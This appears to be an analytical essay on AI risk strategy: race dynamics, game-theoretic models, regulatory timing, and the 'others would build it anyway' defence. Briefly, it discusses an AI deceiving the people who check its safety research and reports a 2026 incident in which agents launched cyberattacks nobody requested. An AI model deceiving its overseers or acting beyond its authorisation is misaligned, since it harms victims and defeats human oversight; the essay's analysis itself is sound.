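Many people in the AI industry hope that more capable AI will help make AI safe. The best argument for waiting is that safety researchers are scarce, while AI systems can work in large numbers at all hours. Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses already matches or exceeds the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it had paid to search. Amodei also expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI systems that people build carelessly or misuse.

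But AI also speeds up dangerous work. Suppose safety research needs eight more years at its present speed, while dangerous capabilities are four years away.

| What AI speeds up | Safety research finished in | Danger arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 years | 4 years |
| Both, fourfold | 2 years | 1 year |
| Only safety research, fourfold | 2 years | 4 years |

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the danger still arrives before the means to control it. The argument therefore supports using new systems for safety research before using them to build more capable ones. A company that relies on this argument but has its AI researchers work mostly on new capabilities is guilty of creative myopia.

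A system clever enough to solve the safety problem might also be clever enough to deceive the people checking its work. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that evidence from such systems could then be suspect. This matters most for the claim that a system has no hidden aims, because a deceptive system would try to produce the same evidence as an honest one. It matters less for results that people can easily verify, such as a flaw in a security filter.

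Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that an equal balance between protection and danger would still not be enough. Safety needs precise control, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. If the capacities for protection and danger grow together, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and these lapses will do more harm as systems become more powerful. Their argument would be weaker if AI made safety grow steadily faster than danger, but nobody has shown that it will.

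The hope that AI will solve AI safety resembles the "Arm the Future" argument for geoengineering, because in both cases people today avoid a burden by relying on a future remedy. But AI developers can test part of this hope now. They could name a safety problem that today's AI should be able to solve, and hold back the next system until today's AI solves it.

### Waiting for more research

Others say that researchers must understand the risks better before governments impose rules. Early rules can focus on the wrong things. Anthropic found its fixed danger levels harder to apply than it expected, and it now considers detailed lists of future safeguards too rigid. A law that copied its 2023 policy might have forced companies to spend money on measures that later proved useless.

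Research is a good reason to delay regulation if the dangerous activity is paused too. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI could help people make biological weapons, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If a study takes nine months and a company releases a new model every four, two newer models will be out before the results arrive. Anyone who wants to delay regulation can then ask for another study.

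In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same problem and calls for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Under this policy, a company that asked for more research would delay itself as well as the regulator, so it would have a reason to finish the research.

Governments can also act on incomplete evidence if they can revise the rules later. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, and tightened it as the evidence improved. For AI, they could start by requiring developers to protect models from theft, report serious incidents and give independent testers access, since these measures would help under many theories of the risk. Permanent limits on a particular training method would need stronger evidence, because they would do a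 lot of harm if the theory behind them were wrong.

Waiting is also risky if the experts are even roughly right. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to assume practical safeguards, the panel still put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 above 10 per cent. This estimate is uncertain, but a government that cites uncertainty only as a reason to delay is holding action to a higher standard of proof than delay.

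### Whether safety measures can raise the danger

Cappelen and colleagues make a more radical objection to safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher, so her fall will be worse. In their view, safety measures may likewise make an eventual AI failure worse by preventing small failures while systems become more powerful.

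The argument has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur. As an example of a failure, they suggest an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to turn out.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

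Suppose that without a safeguard, an AI system fails early, kills 10,000 people and frightens everyone into stopping AI development. With the safeguard, development continues, and a later failure would kill 100 million. The safeguard reduces expected deaths only if the chance of that later failure is below 0.01 per cent (10,000 ÷ 100,000,000). Someone who only slightly doubts that AI must fail would therefore still expect the safeguard to increase deaths.

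The weak point is the assumption that the early failure stops development, or at least makes a later disaster much less likely. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that people stop, and the larger disaster happens if they don't. Expected deaths without the safeguard are then about 50 million, so the safeguard is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the later disaster below about 50 per cent. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests, but their combined stock of warheads kept growing until the 1980s.

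Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. But this assumes that the climber's small falls keep her from reaching a fatal height. If she gets up after each one and eventually climbs just as high, withholding the chalk only adds injuries along the way. In a similar case, they accept that it would be right to save a village from a terrorist even if he will go on to attack a town and a city whatever anyone does. They reply that an AI catastrophe, unlike those later attacks, may not be inevitable. That is reasonable, but if a catastrophe can be avoided, safety measures might be what prevents it.

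The argument also covers only some kinds of safety measure. Chalk helps the climber go higher, whereas a limit on computing power or a pause in training would keep her closer to the ground. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock might be worth having even if she climbs higher, because she could grab one if she fell. They also suggest that their conclusion could support banning some AI research or restricting hardware.

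The argument is strongest against measures that reassure people more than they protect them. If an audit makes a system look safe and so attracts investment in a more powerful one, the audit could increase the eventual danger even if all its findings are true. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a company to pass the audit before training a larger system.

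## How competition raises risk in an AI race

Safety measures usually take time, so a developer that adopts them may lose to a rival that does not. This competitive pressure, known as race dynamics, leads each developer or state to accept more risk than it would if others held back.

### Why haste spreads

A careful developer has to test its systems, delay releases until the results are in, and sometimes abandon a profitable product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that delay hurts a developer most when being first is valuable. The first company can win customers who are reluctant to switch later, and can secure scarce hardware and researchers before its rivals do.

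When one company rushes, caution puts the others at a greater disadvantage. Suppose a company leads its rival by nine months. It can spend six months on testing and stay ahead. But if the rival gains four months by skipping its own tests, the lead shrinks to five months, and the company would fall behind by doing the same testing.

In most industries, companies make their products safe because customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, and an accident may harm people who never bought it.

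But being first may be worth less than developers think. Later entrants can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. The race may also have no finish line. If companies are only trying to stay ahead of one another, the pressure to hurry lasts as long as the gap between them is small.

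### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this mechanism as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
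- The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. When *e* is 0, teams do not care who wins. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

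Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

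*s* = *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose two fully hostile teams (*n* = 2, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1) both start at complete safety. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains about 0.01 in expected payoff from a better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the added risk of disaster, so it makes the cut. Its rival does the same, and they continue until both reach a safety level of 0.5. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the winner's AI now causes a disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

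The result changes if teams know more about their capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, takes more risks the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to try to overtake it. In the table, *k* stands for *en* − *e* + 1, and no safety level can exceed 1.

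| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster | If *μ* is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), for *μ* < *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*k*), for *μ* < *k* | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *μ*/((*n* + 1)*e*), for *μ* < *e* | 1 − *μ*/((*n* + 1)*e*) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/((*n* + 1)*eμ*ⁿ) |

These formulas give the following chances of disaster for the two hostile teams and for three variations, each of which changes one number.

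| Case | Teams know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the hostility (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Danger rises with hostility between teams and with how much a team gains by cutting corners on safety. Adding teams usually raises it too. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

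Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge also raises the risk. Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it is weak or closely followed has no special reason to gamble. But secrecy between states is also dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI capability is harder to assess than numbers of planes or missiles, so two states might go to war because each expected to win.

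The model also scores every disaster as 0, whether it bankrupts the teams or ends humanity. It counts only outcomes for the teams, so the interests of future people don't affect how much safety the teams choose.

### Racing for a prize that nobody should want

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share the industry's resources, they devote a larger fraction to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

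Suppose building AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 200, and otherwise is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if someone does, the losers can expect −80. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

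In this model, more resources per firm always speed up development, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra money can make the race safer because each can afford to spend more on both safety and speed. A firm that credibly commits to caution can also lead its rivals to slow down, which may leave all of them better off.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

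People who think an agreement to stop is impossible often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that this is true only if the risk is low. In its model, two sides each choose whether to race or hold back. A side that builds superintelligence safely gains *W*, and the other side loses the same amount. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability *q*, both sides suffer a much larger loss, *D*. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

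The table gives side A's expected payoffs if *W* is 10 and *D* is 90.

| Choices | 5% risk | 20% risk | 100% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B holds back | 5 | −10 | −90 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 | −90 |
| A holds back, B races | −14 | −26 | −90 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, A does better by racing, whatever B does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, A should hold back if B does and race if B races. This is a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable as long as each side trusts the other. At 100 per cent, the winner and the loser both die, so A can never gain by racing. Game theorists call this game "harmony".

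The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10 per cent here. The essay uses this result to answer the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that rivals could not deter each other from building AGI unless the risk was well above 50 per cent. Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a dangerous AI is already the dangerous act. But in the stag hunt a country has a reason to hold back even if nobody can retaliate, because its AI might kill its own people.

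Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), where they call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma". It has two stable outcomes, one in which both states cooperate and one in which both race.

The higher the risk, the less a state needs to trust its rival before holding back. In the example, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back too is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). This threshold is 44 per cent if the risk is 20 per cent, but 81 per cent if the risk is 12 per cent. When the risk is only just high enough to justify holding back, a small doubt about the other side is enough to restart the race, so verification matters most then.

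Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier, and four of them correspond to rows of the table:

- Developers trust one another.
- All gain a lot if all are careful (both hold back).
- A developer that is careful while others are not loses little (A holds back, B races).
- A developer that takes advantage of others' caution gains little (A races, B holds back).
- All lose a lot if nobody is careful (both race).

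Trust alone cannot prevent a race in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs also have to change, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

### Whose losses count

Smead and Sandler's disagreement with Gardiner over the stag hunt in climate policy also applies to the AI race. They thought that different games could describe different aspects of the same problem, and accused Gardiner of looking for "one big game". Gardiner replied that he already treats the climate problem as several converging problems, but that different games for the same aspect are competing descriptions. There are at least 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, so anyone who picks one has to justify the choice.

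For Gardiner, the choice depends on whom governments represent. If they fully represented future generations, rather than mainly people alive today, they might be so determined to avoid catastrophe that they would act regardless of what others did, as in a harmony game.

The AI example supports Gardiner's point. Suppose the loss of 90 covers only people now alive, and including future people would raise it to 900. The threshold then falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, governments face a prisoner's dilemma if they count only the living, but a stag hunt if they also count future people.

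Selfish hopes raise the threshold instead. A reader commenting on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost forever rather than die of old age. On Bostrom's figures, such a leader stands to gain about 1,360 years of life and risks losing 40, which puts the threshold at 97 per cent.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add differences in capability and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses accepts none. They base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of experts. They measure the harm from losing control, *C*, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

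For two equally capable states, their equations give these results.

| Assumptions | Both race | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize for winning, low uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

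Roussel and colleagues call these worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In a fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. For example, suppose the leader would have a 95 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and the other assumptions match the first row. If the leader pauses, the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent by racing, and it will do so unless *C* is above about 3.9.

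A state that pauses in this model can still finish first, so a "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. Unilateral restraint therefore looks better than in the essay's model, where a side that holds back while its rival races always loses. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single decision-maker, though they acknowledge that an election every four years may push a government towards choices that harm the country in the long run.

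States can partly choose whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI makes winning less valuable and losing less frightening, while a threat to dominate the loser does the opposite. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain and underestimate the risks. If they are right, states could be in a stag hunt but believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and that belief would be enough to make them race.

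### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran a company that competed with one other player's. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps.

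Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose safely and 2 each if both chose unsafely. If only one chose unsafely, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

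The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had been unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk. Players who tied for first faced the same danger, but losers did not.

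The table gives the average points a player could expect if both players made the same choice in every round.

| Player's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe against an unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 60 or 90 per cent, these payoffs form a stag hunt. But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices across rounds, and a single unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who was always safe. Even with the 90 per cent maximum, choosing unsafe in one of nine rounds carried only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and gave an expected score of 99 points.

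From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 than at 60 per cent, and that players' appetite for risk would affect how often they chose unsafe development. The results supported neither prediction.

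The researchers then looked for other explanations and found that the rival's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafely. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who started with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis included first-round choices. After choosing unsafe development against a safe rival, players were slightly more likely to be unsafe if they were ahead. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, even the effect of the rival's last choice was smaller and just missed statistical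 significance.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Constant unsafe development did best when the maximum was 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with unsafe development and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start with safe development and then copy the rival. The researchers chose these strategies after seeing how people had played, so the match with the experiment is not an independent test.

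Every player had a rival, so the experiment did not measure how much less risk people would take without one. The 10 per cent group also played later than the others and included many more South Africans, which makes comparisons with it less reliable. The most important difference from a real AI race is that a setback hurt only the player who caused it. An AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and bystanders, which could make people more careful for others' sake or more willing to gamble because others share the harm. The players also had only a few pounds at stake.

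### Whether developers and states are racing

American leaders often describe AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They advise the United States to avoid provoking such a race, which could lead to war as well as a loss of control over AI.

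Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. American officials may treat a company's plan as evidence of its government's intentions, even though it is not, and in a stag hunt a mistaken belief about the other side can start a race.

Investment is also growing faster than standard theory would predict. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that investors facing great uncertainty should usually wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan attributes this to each country's fear that the other will succeed first. However, both would also speed up if they thought the danger was small or expected large profits along the way, so rising investment alone does not show that fear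 is the cause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. These examples show growing concern, but none required a government to give up an advantage over a rival. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe and the public supports it.

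Companies' promises fit the models better, since OpenAI and Anthropic, like many players in the experiment, make some of their caution conditional on what their rivals do. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may also explain why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions in faster development. Rules that bind every firm would let each slow down without falling behind.

Safety planning is poor, as we would expect from the models. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers in summer 2025 on their preparations against existential risk. Anthropic's D was the highest grade, and five of the seven failed. But competition may not be the main cause, because a company without rivals could also neglect harms that fall mostly on other people.

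Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks looks like an exception. In the Armstrong model, a team with a larger lead can take more precautions, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a believable commitment to caution slows rivals down. If OpenAI and Google also slow down, that will be evidence that caution can spread between competitors much as haste does. If they use the delay to catch up, it will be harder for Anthropic to delay again.

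## The defence that others would build it anyway

Many AI developers say that if they did not build dangerous systems, someone else would. If this justifies building them, developers in the race do nothing wrong and need no excuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI to behave, calls the company's work a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the lead to less careful developers.

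The bet combines two arguments. The first is replaceability, the claim that an act makes no difference because someone else would do it anyway. The second is that it matters a great deal who builds the technology, so careful people should. A company can hold both only if it thinks that AI will arrive whatever the company does, but that how safe AI is depends on who builds it. Taking its rivals' place achieves nothing if they would do exactly what it does. But if the company is safer than they are, its choices make a difference, and it has to ask whether they also do harm.

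### If we stop, others will do the same

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans, and so plainly harms someone. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but none of them could notice the difference any one bandit made. Glover concluded that people must count a tiny harm as a fraction of the total harm. An engineer who is one of a thousand people improving a dangerous system therefore can't dismiss their contribution as too small to matter.

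In the bean example, any bean a bandit leaves stays in the bowl. In an AI race, a rival may build the system that one developer declines to build, so the example does not settle whether "others would build it anyway" is a good defence. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) discusses the "inefficacy argument", according to which, if an act makes no difference to an outcome, that outcome gives people no reason to refrain from the act.

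Derek Parfit tested this reasoning with a case in which two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that justified shooting, neither man would have done anything wrong. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it changes nothing by itself. Otherwise, if five companies raced one another and caused a catastrophe, each could justify its part by pointing to the other four.

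In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew this claim and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought it was enough to judge each person's act by its expected effects, given what that person had reason to believe. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. People should close the third gate, because it saves nine for certain, while each of the others saves five on average.

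On this later view, someone who knew for certain that others would cause exactly the same disaster might have no reason to refrain, but no AI developer knows this. In a world of eight billion people, a company whose withdrawal lowered the risk of extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average.

Parfit also allowed that two people can act wrongly together even if each does the best they can, given what the other does. A person deciding alone treats the other's choice as part of the circumstances, but when the two ask what they should do together, both choices are open. Racing might therefore be each company's best response to its rivals even though the race as a whole is wrong. Executives who can talk to one another, or ask for a law that binds them all, have less reason to treat their rivals' conduct as fixed.

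Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argued that people can accept Parfit's original view without thinking that merely taking part is bad in itself. An act's relevant effects may include what it causes together with other acts. Philosophers still disagree about why joint harms are wrong, but neither of Parfit's views justifies every member of the group.

Rivals are also rarely perfect substitutes. If the leading company stops, the next one needs time to reach the same point, and safety researchers can use that time. Some of the leader's engineers may leave the field instead of joining a competitor. Others will join one, so replaceability reduces the effect of stopping but seldom eliminates it.

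The argument may appeal most to individual employees. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon said people there had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Each of them may be right that their own resignation would change little. But if several hundred together refused to work on a dangerous system, the company might have to delay it.

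### Better us than them

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei gives a strong current version of the second argument. He writes that by building AI carefully, Anthropic could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist", partly through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract the best people and other companies copy their practices. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them.

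Amodei adds that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he thinks a company has more influence if it leads, and concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Whether a careful developer lowers the risk depends on four quantities:

- *q* is the chance that it ends up in front.
- *d*ₒ is the risk of catastrophe if another developer is in front.
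- *d*ₛ is the risk if the careful developer itself is in front.
- *a* is the risk it adds by speeding everyone up.

If the developer stays out, the risk is *d*ₒ. If it joins, the risk is *qd*ₛ + (1 − *q*)*d*ₒ + *a*. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if

*q*(*d*ₒ − *d*ₛ) > *a*.

Suppose a developer that joins the race has a 30 per cent chance of leading. The risk is 20 per cent if others lead and 15 per cent if it leads, but its joining adds 2 percentage points. If the developer stays out, the total risk is 20 per cent. If it joins, its greater care lowers the risk by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points, but its entry adds 2, so the total rises to 20.5 per cent. The table shows this case and three others, each of which changes one number.

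| Case | Reduction from greater care | Added by speeding up | Total risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.5 points | 2 points | 20.5% |
| 50% chance of leading | 2.5 points | 2 points | 19.5% |
| 10% risk with itself in front | 3 points | 2 points | 19% |
| Half the added risk | 1.5 points | 1 point | 19.5% |

If the other figures stay the same, joining lowers the risk when the developer's chance of leading is above 40 per cent, its own risk is below about 13.3 per cent, or it adds less than 1.5 percentage points.

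The condition leaves out Amodei's Race to the Top, which would make rivals safer too. If the developer's example lowered the risk by 1 point whenever a rival led, joining would cut the total risk by another 0.7 points (0.7 × 1), to 19.8 per cent. Even a developer that never led could justify joining this way, but with these numbers it would have to lower its rivals' risk by more than 2 points.

However, success would weaken the case for staying in front. If rivals' risk fell from 20 to 16 per cent, a developer with a risk of 15 per cent would be only 1 percentage point safer than them, so it should be less willing to speed up the race to keep its lead.

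The same test applies to every decision to speed up after joining the race. In the original example, raising the chance of leading from 30 to 35 per cent removes a quarter of a point of risk (0.05 × 5), so speeding up is justified only if it adds less risk than that. A developer also has to compare racing with its other options, such as building more slowly while campaigning for regulation. If it rules those out only because it would lose customers, it is guilty of creative myopia.

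Some philosophers would object even if the condition were met. In an example by Bernard Williams, George, a chemist, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that comparing only the outcomes leaves out George's special responsibility for what he himself does. In the case with a total risk of 19 per cent, the developer likewise accepts a 3 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.10) that it will itself cause the catastrophe.

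*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises a related objection about companies that might mistreat conscious digital minds to keep up with worse competitors. It argues that people rightly set a very high bar for harming some individuals to possibly benefit others. This objection is weaker against a developer that actually reduces the risk of extinction, because the people it endangers also benefit, though they still have no say in the decision.

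### What the evidence says about the numbers

Nobody has measured any of the four quantities, but events in 2025 and 2026 bear on all of them.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) said in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, which suggests that *q* is fairly high for Anthropic. But a narrow lead may not give it time to be more careful than its rivals. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, predicts that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month to use for safety research when it matters most. If so, *d*ₛ may be close to *d*ₒ.

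Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is more careful than other developers. CA23 considers its models obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled from China. These decisions probably cost it money, so they are better evidence of care than a written promise.

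In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the attacks as one company's failure. His admission about Anthropic is credible because it weakens the company's claim to be different. Anthropic's top grade from the Future of Life Institute, which was only a D, also weakens that claim.

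The gap also depends on whether careful work is enough to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei says that with the right choices, developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If nobody knows how to control such a system, the most careful company may be only slightly safer than the least careful.

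As for *a*, Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, lists three ways Anthropic may have sped up the race: advancing the most capable models, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and giving Chinese developers stronger models to copy. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about three months before he wrote the letter. He says the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. If he is right, the original estimate of *a* no longer describes what the company does.

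Critics give Anthropic more credit for its influence on rivals. CA23 thinks the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and Zarkesh says it set important precedents for safety and transparency. In the original example, though, the result depended on a difference of half a percentage point. No one can estimate these effects nearly that precisely, so the decision depends heavily on whose guesses people trust.

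### Why each racer trusts itself most

Developers have used this argument against one another for more than a decade. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that year. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. Bengio observes that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy the technology morally.

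Developers who each think they are safer than the others can't all be right, and their mistakes add up. Suppose one company is developing AI with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A second group thinks its own risk would be 10 per cent and gives itself an even chance of leading. It expects to remove 5 points of risk and add 2, so it joins. A third group also puts its own risk at 10 per cent but gives itself a one in three chance of leading, so it expects to remove 3.3 points and add 2, and it joins too. If all three are equally dangerous, the risk has risen to 24 per cent, although both newcomers believe they reduced it.

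The people who decide to join are also the most likely to have overestimated themselves. Suppose ten groups consider founding an AI company, and a new company would make the world less safe. If each group has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". The founders' sincerity does little to protect against it, because groups with more modest views of themselves stay out.

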